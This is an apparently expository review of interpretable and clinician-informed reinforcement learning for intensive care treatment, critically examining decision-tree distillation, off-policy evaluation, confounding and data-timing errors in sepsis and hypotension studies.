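Suppose a policy gives a low dose of vasopressor when mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg, but no dose if lactate is also above 4 mmol/L. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, so this rule withholds treatment from the sicker patients. An intensive care doctor who read the rule would probably object before it harmed anyone. In a neural network, the same mistake would be spread over thousands of numbers, and she might find it only by testing the network on a patient with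 both low pressure and high lactate.

Clinicians can also see what a readable rule leaves out. On the hypothetical ward with the clammy patients, a doctor could see that no rule refers to the patient's skin. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, points out that a readable model of doctors' choices helps people reason about whether the records contain every confounder.

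A team can produce a readable policy in two ways. The first is to search only among rules short enough for clinicians to read, so that the rules they review are the policy itself. *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes* (Lakkaraju, 2016) did this for asthma with a list of if-then-else rules designed to balance outcomes against costs. *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search* (Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel, 2022) used rules of the form "treat if A and B, or if C and D", which clinical experts rated as highly interpretable. The second way is to train an opaque network and then fit a readable copy to it, a method called distillation. If the hospital then runs the network instead of the copy, patients are treated under a different policy from the one their doctors approved.

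### Copying a network into a tree

The copy is often a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the patient that ends in a treatment. Lan, Yu and Charles built such trees for sepsis in *From Black Box to Bedside*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They trained deep Q-networks on MIMIC-III with a behaviour-cloning term added to the training objective, then distilled the networks into shallow trees. The added term raised agreement with clinicians from 0.231 to 0.906 with no loss of estimated value. The trees' *fidelity*, the share of decisions in which the tree recommends the same treatment as the network, was at least 0.998.

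Agreement rose largely because the method's added term rewards it. Agreement can also be high merely because doctors usually make the same choice. In the hourly records that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used for *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, doctors gave neither fluids nor vasopressors in 83% of time steps, so a policy of never treating anyone would have scored 0.83 on agreement.

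If Lan and colleagues measured both agreement figures on the same decisions, the two networks recommended different treatments at least 67% of the time. Yet the evaluation gave both networks the same value, although one departed further from practice. Its departures may not have helped patients, or the evaluation may have been unable to detect a benefit.

Fidelity is high for a similar reason, since the tree is trained to match the network. The behaviour-cloning term may have made matching easier. If it leads the network to give the low dose to 95% of patients, a tree that gives every patient the low dose has a fidelity of 0.95. The figure of 0.998 is an average over single decisions. Over 18 decisions, if mismatches fall at random, about one patient in 28 would get at least one treatment that the network would not have given. If the mismatches fall mainly on rare, very sick patients, the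 mismatch rate for those patients is higher than the average.

A single dose that differs from the original policy's can also leave a patient in a slightly different state, one for which the copy may have had no examples. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, warn of this problem in behaviour cloning generally. In the tasks of *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), plain copying worked less well than a method that trains the copy on the situations its own decisions lead to. Using that method for sepsis would require a simulator good enough to predict how patients would respond to the copy's doses.

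The readable rule that most closely copies the network is not always the best one, even by the network's own estimates. Suppose a short tree cannot separate two groups of patients. For 60 of them, the network estimates the value of the high dose at 0.80 and the low dose at 0.78. For the other 40, it estimates 0.60 for the high dose and 0.82 for the low dose. The closest copy gives everybody the high dose, which matches the network's choice for 60% of patients (its fidelity) and has an average value of 0.72. Giving everybody the low dose has a fidelity of only 40%, but an average value of about 0.80. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues (2021) distinguish between solving the problem without limits and then projecting the answer onto a tree, and looking for the best tree directly.

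Distillation can still be useful, because a tree with a fidelity of 0.998 describes the network well and doctors could learn a lot from reading it. But the two headline figures measure only how closely the network resembles the doctors and how closely the tree resembles the network. They don't measure whether patients would do better, or whether a doctor who read the tree would notice a mistake in it.

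### Writing down what most doctors do

Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, fit a decision tree, rather than an opaque network, to predict which treatment doctors will choose. Each final branch, or leaf, holds patients whom doctors treat in similar ways, and the policy gives everyone in a leaf the treatment that doctors in the records most often chose there.

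A looser version keeps the $k$ most common treatments and chooses among them in the same proportions as the doctors. For the toy patient, $k=1$ gives the low dose, worth 0.78. With $k=2$, two thirds of patients like her get the low dose and one third get nothing, for an average of 0.753. This is slightly worse than the doctors' 0.758 because no one gets the high dose. Another version picks whichever of the $k$ most common treatments had the best average outcome in the leaf.

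The team tested this on sepsis and on rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic disease that inflames the joints. Arthritis patients often stay on the same drug for years, so most of the branches in a single tree depended on the patient's current drug. The team instead used three trees, one for the first prescription, one for whether the doctor changes the treatment, and one for what the doctor changes it to. A rheumatologist can compare these trees with the treatment guidelines. The most common first choice, a drug that blocks the inflammatory protein TNF, matches the guidelines.

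The readable trees predicted what doctors would do about as accurately as a recurrent neural network. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the trees scored 94.9 for arthritis and 86.8 for sepsis, and the network scored 91.8 and 88.1.

The sepsis results, which the 2025 preprint of the paper gives in full, are the best example in this literature of how unreliable an estimated value can be. Values are on a scale from −100 to +100. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients, out of about 2,300 in the test set, whose records determine the estimate.

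| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Treatment chosen at random | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Choosing treatments at random scored highest in the first column, but that estimate is based on fewer than two patients. The majority vote has a more reliable estimate, but it may not improve on current practice for sepsis, because its middle range over 50 random splits of the data, from 66.8 to 82.9, includes the score for current practice.

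The arthritis result is stronger. Estimated disease activity under the majority vote was 1.8 points lower per visit than under current practice, on a scale where 10 separates low from moderate activity, and the effective sample size was 406. The ranges for the two estimates did not overlap, but they too come from repeated splits of the same 1,565 patients and so understate the uncertainty. Confounding could still explain the gain. The most common choice for a settled patient is to continue the same drug, and doctors may do so because they see signs that it is working which the registry does not record. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not contain every confounder.

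### What a sensible-looking policy costs

If readable policies were much worse for patients, doctors might reasonably accept an opaque one. Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, measured the loss for high blood pressure. They define the price of interpretability as

$$PI=J_{\pi^*}-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_I}J_\pi$$

where $J_\pi$ is the total health expected under policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy of any kind, and $\Pi_I$ is the set of policies that count as interpretable. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years, where one is a year in full health.

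Their main restriction is that a policy must be *monotone*, meaning that a sicker patient never gets less intensive treatment than a healthier one. The unrestricted optimal policy breaks this rule. For a 45-year-old with mildly raised blood pressure, it prescribes one drug until the patient has a heart attack or stroke, then stops it. Most doctors would do the reverse. The team says this is likely because the largest gains in the model come from keeping people healthy. After a heart attack or stroke, the drug's extra benefit in the model is smaller than the burden of taking it.

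The team calculated treatment plans for 4,590 people aged 40 to 60, who represent 66.5 million Americans. Compared with clinical guidelines, the optimal policy saved 3,262 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 people, and the best monotone policy saved 3,246. Requiring the policy to be monotone, so that it looks sensible, therefore reduced the gain by about 16 years per 100,000 people. That is less than an hour and a half per person, out of a gain of about 12 days.

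That loss is very small, but it was about the same when the team reversed the order, so that people who had had a heart attack or stroke could never get more treatment than healthy people. In that check, the loss was 18.2 with the reversed order and 18.3 with the sensible one. Almost any order causes little loss when everyone starts out healthy and few fall ill within ten years. When the team spread the starting population evenly across the states of health, the loss rose to 129. It also rose, to 71, when they ranked drugs by their effect on diastolic pressure, which their risk model does not use. So the small loss depends on who the patients are and on the ranking of the treatments.

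Garcia and colleagues say that by "interpretable" they mean consistent with clinical intuition rather than transparent. A monotone policy over 196 drug combinations could still be hard to read. The same model produced the plans and scored them, so the estimated loss from requiring a monotone policy assumes that the model is right. *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension* relaxes the assumption that researchers know exactly how patients' health will develop.

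### Inspecting what the program expects to happen

Doctors can also find faults in a policy without reading its rules, by checking what the program predicts will happen to a particular patient. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) built a replica of the AI Clinician from 20,090 admissions in MIMIC-III and examined it this way.

1. Find patients for whom the policy recommends far more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, or for whom the program predicts a far better outcome than actually occurred.
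2. Simulate several courses for each patient, using the program's own model of how patients respond.
3. Have a clinician compare the simulated courses with the real one and with the medical notes.
4. Turn whatever looks wrong into a question, and test it on all the data.

One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors and were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid. The policy recommended restarting the fluids and vasopressors, with 848 ml of fluid over four hours. In some simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, and in most she left while still on one. In practice, doctors wean patients off vasopressors and watch them for a while before they leave intensive care.

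The second patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. He and his family eventually chose comfort care, and he died. The program had no information about the tumour, and in all five simulations he was alive after 90 days because he received different doses of fluid and vasopressor.

Looking for causes, Ji and colleagues found that doctors had treated patients in the first patient's state as aggressively as the policy recommended only six times, and all six patients survived. With the usual treatment, 148 of 161 survived, or 92%. The program selected the aggressive treatment because of its perfect survival rate. But if the true survival rate were 92% with either treatment, six patients in a row would all survive about 60% of the time. Six examples were also just enough to pass the AI Clinician's filter for rare treatments. The problem was common. In the 100 states where the recommended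 treatment was rarest, it had 6.4 examples on average, while the usual one had 154.5. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of those states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87.

The early discharges came from a shortcut in preparing the data. The records stop after 20 steps, and the programmers treated every patient still in intensive care at that point as having reached the final outcome. The program's states do not include the time, so it could not learn that these endings all happen at step 20. It spread them over the whole stay, which gave critically ill simulated patients a fair chance of leaving at any moment. The AI Clinician's developers had compared the average length of simulated and real stays, but the averages can match even when the distributions differ.

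Discharge on vasopressors had a related cause. Each four-hour step records only the highest dose, so a patient who needed the drug briefly at the start of a step appears to have been on it at the end. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% ended on a vasopressor in the training data, compared with 52.8% in the simulations. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) later examined the length of the step.

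This is good evidence that a clinician's reading can uncover faults that a single performance score misses. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose the most extreme cases, so the two patients don't show how often the policy goes wrong, but the counts across the data show that the faults were widespread. The team did not go on to train a corrected policy.

### A policy that changed after clinicians read it

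Zhang and colleagues studied hypotension (low blood pressure) in 15,653 intensive care stays and simplified the problem until the whole policy fitted in one figure. The idea is to ask the program for advice only where doctors disagree.

1. Choose the measurements that best predict what doctors do, and add others that clinicians consider important.
2. For each hour of low blood pressure, find very similar patients. If at least 20 of them got one treatment and at least 20 got another, mark that hour as a decision point.
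3. Group the decision points into regions. Split a region if the patients who got different treatments differ clearly from each other, or if patients often leave the region and soon return.
4. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with the regions as states, and leave all other hours to usual practice.

Without the split for returning patients, patients could circle back to the same region, and the program might learn to "freeze time" and never reach a death. The procedure reduced 102,844 time points to 19 regions, each with up to four options: nothing, fluids, vasopressors or both.

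An earlier version, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021), had 33 groups. Clinicians who saw the results asked for more measurements and for a focus on patients whose mean arterial pressure was below 65. In the later version, the estimated gain over current practice rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for the policy based on survival. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the feedback improved the policy. It may have, but the two gains are not directly comparable because the versions cover different decision points. The largest group in the earlier version held 117,730 decision points, more than the entire training set of the later one.

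The clinicians' findings about the final policy are more persuasive. Some of its advice made sense, such as not treating a patient with borderline blood pressure and otherwise normal results. Other advice looked doubtful. In one region, the policy recommended more fluid for patients who had already received a lot and needed a high concentration of oxygen, even though the extra fluid could end up in their lungs. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment. The team marked these cases for further investigation and did not claim that the policy was correct.

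### Letting a computer do some of the reading

Most doctors could read through nineteen regions, but 750 states are too many. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model checker, a program that works out whether a system can ever enter a given condition and how likely that is. The tool considers only the states a patient could reach under the policy and labels them in clinical terms. A doctor could then state a requirement, for example that patients with normal blood pressure should almost never end up on the highest vasopressor dose, and have the tool check it. The answer applies only to the program's model of patients, though. In the replica of the AI Clinician, a check of how soon patients leave intensive care would have given the same falsely optimistic result that Ji's team found.

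Another approach puts doctors' rules inside the program. *Delphi* (Tao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network for sepsis with rules such as "if arterial pressure is low and lactate is high, recommend a medium dose of vasopressor". In the paper's example, a patient's pressure of 55 counts as 0.9 "low", and a lactate of 3.8 counts as 0.7 "high". The rule's strength for this patient is the product of these two values and the rule's learned weight of 0.8, or about 0.5. A doctor can disagree with any of those numbers. But some of the rules come from a previously trained network rather than from guidelines, and the final choice also depends on the new network's action values. A language model then writes an account of the decision for the doctor, which could sound convincing even when the dose is wrong.

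### When a rule is plausible and wrong

The main objection to this view is that clinicians who read a rule can judge whether it is plausible, but a plausible rule can still be wrong about cause and effect. A decision tree trained on data from the ward with the clammy patients would recommend the low dose for everyone. Doctors would probably approve the tree because they usually choose that dose themselves, even though it would harm the clammy patients.

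Reviewers can also reject a good rule. If the hypertension model is correct, every doctor who changes its odd-looking optimal policy makes patients very slightly worse off. And a knowledgeable reviewer can find a reason for almost any rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy withholds treatment in the most severe hypotension because nothing helps those patients much. That may be true, but confounding would produce the same advice if doctors treated the patients they were most worried about, and readers cannot tell from the figure which explanation is right.

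Defenders reply that errors are at least easier to find in a policy people can read. Their best support is that statistical evaluation can fail badly. Ji and colleagues note that a policy of never giving any drugs has scored well against current practice in the usual evaluations, and in Matsson's sepsis test the random policy scored best. No doctor would approve either policy after reading it. Reviewers who read a policy therefore catch some errors that statistical evaluation misses, but only those that look strange. Neither Ji's team nor Zhang's planted mistakes in a policy to see how many the reviewers would find, so the share of errors they catch is unknown.

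A readable policy is also easier to repair. Once a doctor notices that the tree doesn't take skin into account, the ward can start recording it, and a later policy can give clammy patients the high dose. Old records are less helpful. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the records of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the policy's advice, hoping to learn why. The notes contained general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no reasons for the particular treatments, so the team had to ask other clinicians to guess.

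## The case that resemblance to doctors is not evidence

Critics of the field argue that patients may do worse under a policy even if doctors chose its goal, its treatment choices are close to theirs, and they reviewed and approved it. These critics want people to trust a policy only as far as somebody has shown that it helps patients, whatever expertise went into it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, writes that a policy's good score on historical data "is not evidence that it will improve care".

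The argument applies even when doctors are good at their job. They give the strongest treatment to the patients most likely to die, which makes their records misleading.

### How a helpful drug can look harmful

Suppose 500 patients have severe sepsis and 500 have mild sepsis. A drug raises survival from 50% to 60% in the severe cases and from 90% to 95% in the mild ones, so everyone should get it. Doctors can see who is severely ill, and they give the drug to 80% of those patients but only 20% of the others.

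| Patients | Given the drug | Survived | Not given it | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| All | 500 | 335 (67%) | 500 | 410 (82%) |

The drug helps both groups, but four fifths of the people who got it were severely ill, so the bottom row makes it look as if the drug kills 15 patients in every 100. A program given only the bottom row would learn never to give the drug.

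If the records include severity, the correction is simple. Compare patients within each group, then weight the groups by their size:

$$P(\text{survival if everyone gets } a)=\sum_{s}P(\text{survival}\mid a,s)\,P(s)$$

Here $a$ is the treatment and $s$ is the severity. The answer is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 77.5% with the drug and 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 70% without it.

Now suppose the records do include severity, but the entry is wrong for one patient in five in each group, while doctors go by what they see at the bedside. Among patients recorded as severe, survival is 62% with the drug and 70% without it. Among those recorded as mild, it is 78% with the drug and 88% without it. After the same correction, the drug still appears to lower survival, from 79% to 70%. Adjusting for this imperfect measure removed only about a quarter of the error in the drug's estimated effect, so reporting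 that a study adjusted for severity is not enough.

Something similar happened with real sepsis records. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Omer Gottesman and colleagues (2018) trained policies on 19,275 intensive care patients and found that the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Doctors had treated most of those patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so the program compared bad results for the usual treatment with almost no results for the alternative, and rated the alternative higher.

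### Why matching a policy proves little

Komorowski and colleagues presented the low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations as support for the policy. The example of the 1,000 patients shows why this support is weak. Doctors' decisions matched the policy "never give the drug" for 500 patients, of whom 82% survived, and departed from it for the other 500, of whom 67% survived. The policy looks excellent by this test, but overall survival would fall from 74.5% to 70% if the hospital adopted it.

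Gottesman and colleagues ran the test on three sepsis policies, plotting mortality against the gap between the dose each policy recommended and the dose the patient got. They had trained one of the policies, another chose doses at random, and the third never treated anybody. All three produced a U-shaped curve with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero, much like the AI Clinician's. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

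Part of the explanation is that sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often. The rest comes from how researchers divide doses into levels. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose at every level except the highest is close to zero on the graph's scale. The graph therefore mostly shows how the dose doctors gave relates to the patient's risk of death, whatever a policy recommends.

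Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers, helped write the paper that made this criticism. It appeared some months before the AI Clinician did.

Clinician agreement has the same weakness. Here are three policies for the 1,000 patients, with the share of decisions on which each agrees with the doctors:

| Policy | Clinician agreement | Survival if adopted |
|---|---|---|
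| Drug for everyone | 50% | 77.5% |
| Drug for severe cases only | 80% | 75% |
| Drug for no one | 50% | 70% |

The best and worst policies agree with doctors equally often, so the agreement rates in the middle column can't be used to decide which policy to adopt. The policy that agrees with doctors most often is a little better than current practice, because it gives the drug to the severe cases they missed, but it is not the best.

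### The dispute over the AI Clinician

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out that, in the AI Clinician's own published results, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions of the model. Septic patients in intensive care often need these treatments to survive, so Jeter's team suspected a problem with the evaluation.

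They blamed importance sampling, which relies on patients whose doctors did roughly what the policy recommends. Suppose a very sick patient gets the right treatment and dies. Her death lowers the clinicians' score. If the policy recommends something different for her, her record gets almost no weight, so her death hardly affects the policy's score. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases.

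Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug score was meaningless because the method discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI policy's score, since a policy shaped by a bias towards untreated patients would mostly recommend no treatment, and theirs recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

The first part of this reply concedes that the method can score two policies on different kinds of patient. A doctor who sees only the two scores has no warning of this. The second part rules out one way a score can mislead, but not others. A policy can recommend plenty of drugs and still match mainly patients with short stays in intensive care, because a short stay gives the policy and the doctors fewer chances to disagree. Gottesman and colleagues found this with a similar policy. Of 3,855 test patients,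 only 25 on average had records that matched it throughout, and those patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy of always choosing doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients, who stayed for 6 steps. These counts don't carry over exactly to the AI Clinician, because its developers evaluated a softened version of their policy, which uses more of the records.

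Jeter's team also built their own version of the system, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed one patient whose mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period while their program recommended no treatment. This is poor evidence against the AI Clinician because it involves a single patient and a different model, trained on different patients, as Komorowski's team pointed out. They also noticed that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours while hardly raising the vasopressor dose, and suspected the doctors had a reason that the data did not show. If they are right, this case is an example of how missing information makes all these records hard to learn from.

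The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the program for keeping blood pressure up, so that it would learn what vasopressors are for. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets in sepsis, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements have sometimes reduced long-term survival. A reward that looks right to a doctor may therefore be wrong, which is a problem for anyone hoping to fix these policies by asking clinicians for more detailed goals.

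### Scores that change with the set-up

Confounding aside, the scores are also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups with a standard clustering algorithm, learned a policy, and repeated the procedure four times, changing only the algorithm's random starting point. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, the figure fell to 14%. A clinician who approved the first policy would have approved one of several very different policies the same data could have produced.

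*Position* (2024), a paper calling for a critical reassessment of the field, reports a larger test with more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Results varied significantly with the evaluation metric and with how the researchers defined the problem. In some set-ups, choosing treatments at random beat following the learned policies.

*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a 2026 thesis, compared three ways of learning vasopressor doses, one of them plain behaviour cloning. All three produced policies that looked clinically plausible, giving more of the drug when blood pressure was low and less when it was high. The thesis then scored the policies with two estimators, weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model on the records to predict the total reward a policy would earn. The estimates varied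 substantially and their confidence intervals overlapped, so neither the estimates nor clinical plausibility distinguished the three policies.

### When the state includes the future

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. A vasopressor acts almost at once, so a patient's pressure can fall, be treated and recover within a single step. This leads researchers to line up measurements and treatments incorrectly. Here is one four-hour step for the toy patient, from 08:00 to noon.

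1. At 08:15, her mean arterial pressure is 55 mmHg, well below the target of 65.
2. At 08:30, the doctor starts a vasopressor.
3. The drug works. At 09:15, 10:15 and 11:15, her pressure is 75, 76 and 74.
4. A programmer preparing the data averages the four readings and gets 70. This becomes her state for the window, and the vasopressor becomes the action.
5. The program learns from a record in which a doctor apparently gave a vasopressor to a patient whose pressure was already 70.

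The state is supposed to describe the patient before the decision, but three of the four readings were taken afterwards and show the drug's effect. At the bedside, the program would have to make its recommendation at 08:15, when the only reading is 55. In the training data, the windows that average 55 belong largely to patients whose pressure stayed low for four hours, either because nobody treated them or because the treatment failed. Patients whose treatment worked are recorded with an average of 70 instead. The drug may therefore look useless for the patients who need it.

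Tang and colleagues, in a 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, found this timing error in 80% of the sepsis papers they examined. It affected both the treatments the learned policies recommended and mortality in simulation. Clinical involvement in such projects had not prevented it, which isn't very surprising. The mistake is in the code that produced the data, and a doctor looking through the data would see nothing wrong. Intensive care doctors are used to seeing patients with a blood pressure of 70 and a vasopressor running, because that is how a patient looks when the drug is working.

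The fix is to take the state from the window before the treatment. The measurements from 04:00 to 08:00 then form the state, and the action is whatever the doctor gave between 08:00 and noon. This way, the state cannot include any reading taken after the treatment.

#### The fix has a cost

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, point out that the corrected method can reverse cause and effect. Suppose the toy patient's pressure averaged 68 between 04:00 and 08:00. The doctor acted because of the 55 at 08:15, but that reading now belongs to the *next* state. In the data, the doctor started a vasopressor at a pressure of 68, and the fall to 55 looks like a result of the drug.

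They examined real patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, looking for cases where a glucose reading prompted a change in the insulin rate within the same time window. Dividing the data into windows reversed the apparent order of the reading and the rate change in over 70% of these cases. The share was high even with one-hour windows and rose with longer ones. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate decisions into one.

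Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients from a diabetes simulator that American regulators accept in place of animal studies. They made the time between treatment decisions irregular, as it is on a ward. A program trained by trial and error stood in for a competent clinician and generated the treatment records. They trained three offline methods on the original records and again on versions resampled to regular intervals, then let each resulting policy treat the virtual patients.

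With the original timing, the two methods designed to improve on the records did much better than the simulated clinician. When the records were resampled into four-hour windows, all three methods did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data. One of the three was behaviour cloning, which aims only to copy the clinician. It treated patients worse than the clinician did because the resampled records no longer showed what the clinician had done.

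Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect any of this when it used the same resampled data. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times those of the simulated clinician for policies that actually did no better than the clinician. Its predictions were fairly accurate on data with the original timing. Evaluating a policy on data prepared the same way as its training data can therefore hide errors that the preparation introduced.

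The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis. In the simulator, the gaps between decisions were random, whereas real doctors come back sooner when a patient is getting worse. The program also had fewer measurements than an intensive care record provides. But Frost and colleagues could compare each prediction with what actually happened to the patients, which work on hospital records cannot do.

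#### Would shorter steps help?

An obvious response is to use shorter windows. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Yingchuan Sun and Shengpu Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC-III patients, using the corrected alignment for all of them. A dose per hour and a dose per four hours are different actions, so Sun and Tang had to rescale the fluid doses and translate each policy's recommendations before testing it on data with another step length. Shorter steps also make importance sampling less reliable, because an 80-hour record contains 80 one-hour steps but only 20 four-hour steps. They capped the importance weights to keep the estimates usable.

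When training used a single fixed estimate of how clinicians behave, policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall and were the most stable. This pattern changed when the estimate was learned during training. These results give some reason to abandon the four-hour step, which most sepsis studies adopted from the AI Clinician, but no particular length has proved best. Frost and colleagues prefer to keep the natural gaps between decisions and use a form of reinforcement learning that accounts for the length of each gap.

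### A close copy that failed a clinical test

Even with accurate timing, the doctors' behaviour may not be worth copying in every case. In intensive care, a doctor may reduce a vasopressor because the patient is recovering, or because the patient is dying and the family has chosen comfort care. The records often omit the reason. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, suspected that a program could learn from the comfort-care cases to reduce the drug in patients whom doctors were still trying to save.

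They trained two models on MIMIC-III. The first, MedDT, predicts the clinician's next dose from the patient's measurements and previous doses. The second, their own HCT-RL, does not receive previous doses and combines imitation with learning from outcomes. MedDT scored better on the usual measures. Its average squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its fitted Q-evaluation score was slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4).

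Ren and Liao then varied only lactate, setting it to the same level for every test patient and repeating this for 15 levels from low to very high. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, so the recommended treatment should increase as lactate rises. HCT-RL increased it by about 10%, while MedDT cut it by about 15% and then partly reversed the cut at the highest levels. In a further test on MIMIC-IV, MedDT recommended *less* vasopressor for low blood pressure when the patient's heart rate and lactate were also worsening.

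This is the most direct evidence in the field that a model can closely resemble doctors and still give alarming advice. The explanation is less certain, because Ren and Liao did not check whether the patients behind the pattern were receiving comfort care. They say their data preparation follows the AI Clinician's. As Ji and colleagues describe it, that procedure already excludes some likely comfort-care patients, namely those who died within a day of the end of the data after doctors had stopped their vasopressors. The test may also be unfair to MedDT, because it raises a patient's lactate without changing her earlier doses, a combination that may rarely occur on a ward.

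HCT-RL's success calls for the same caution. Its designers also designed the test, and passing it means the model's doses move in the direction guidelines recommend. This is another kind of resemblance to clinicians and doesn't show that patients would live longer.

### What each kind of study can establish

Zhao arranges the kinds of evidence as a ladder with six rungs. The higher rungs depend on the lower ones but do not replace them.

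| Rung | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The states, treatments and reward make clinical sense | Whether the records can answer the question |
| Identification | The records can support a fair comparison | Which policy is better |
| Estimation | The policy's expected results, if the assumptions hold | Whether they do hold, and how clinicians would use the advice |
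| Stress testing | The conditions under which the policy stays acceptable | Whether it helps in practice |
| Prospective study | Whether it helps in the setting studied | Whether it helps elsewhere, or in five years |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Whether the benefit lasts after launch | Whether it would last at another hospital |

Most work on combining clinicians' expertise with reinforcement learning belongs on the first three rungs. Clinicians strengthen the formulation when they help write a reward for ventilation. The AI Clinician's score is an estimate, and Ren and Liao's lactate test is a stress test. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 evaluated their policies only on past records.

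Resemblance to doctors does have a place on the second rung of the ladder, because it makes a comparison with current practice fairer. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to limit themselves to treatments doctors actually gave and to policies similar to theirs, mainly because such policies are easier to test. In practice, this leads to methods similar to those based on the view that a learner should stay close to clinicians, but the policy still has to pass the test. Zhao similarly says that the caution of algorithms that avoid rarely used treatments is a statistical property and doesn't guarantee that they are safe for patients.

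Zhao sees value in work on old records, which can rule out bad policies with little effort and find patterns worth testing. Zhao calls it an early result, not a failed clinical trial. The next steps are external validation and a silent trial, in which the program runs on live patients' data but nobody sees its advice. Limited use by clinicians and a controlled study come after that. Decisions should require more evidence the faster they take effect and the harder they are to undo, so a dose of norepinephrine needs more evidence than a reminder to exercise.

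### What expertise can still catch

People who favour involving clinicians can accept nearly all of this and reply that clinicians could prevent several of these errors, most clearly confounding. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the drug seemed to lower survival by 9 percentage points when the severity entries were wrong for one patient in five, but correcting the entries showed that it raised survival by 7.5 points. No statistical test on the records would have revealed the problem, but a doctor who knew that the ward's severity scores were often wrong could have pointed it out. Gottesman and colleagues likewise want researchers to ask clinicians what information guides their decisions and whether the records capture it.

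The rule that excludes likely comfort-care patients relies on the same kind of knowledge. A statistician might have kept patients whose vasopressors stopped shortly before death, since they look no different from other patients in the data.

Clinicians can also notice when a program's predictions are physically implausible. A vasopressor should raise blood pressure within about half an hour. Ji and colleagues compared a real patient with simulations from their replica of the AI Clinician. In one simulation, the patient received a large dose between hours 32 and 36, but her blood pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44. Anyone who has treated patients with a vasopressor would suspect that the model had not learned the drug's effect.

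Gottesman's team trained a program that could decide only when to intubate a patient, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. They traced the excess to the program's limited options. Intubation was the only treatment it could offer, so it recommended intubation for anyone who needed more care. When they added fluids and vasopressors, the excess disappeared.

Advice to leave the sickest patients almost untreated is just as easy to spot. If the same confounding had lowered the recommended vasopressor dose by only a tenth, a doctor would probably have mistaken the lower dose for ordinary caution.

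## Does clinical knowledge make learning faster?

Yazzourh and colleagues claim that clinicians may help a program learn a treatment policy sooner, even when the clinicians cannot show that the policy will help patients. Their review includes two relevant studies, on anaemia and ventilation, but neither measured the kind of speed that would help most with hospital records.

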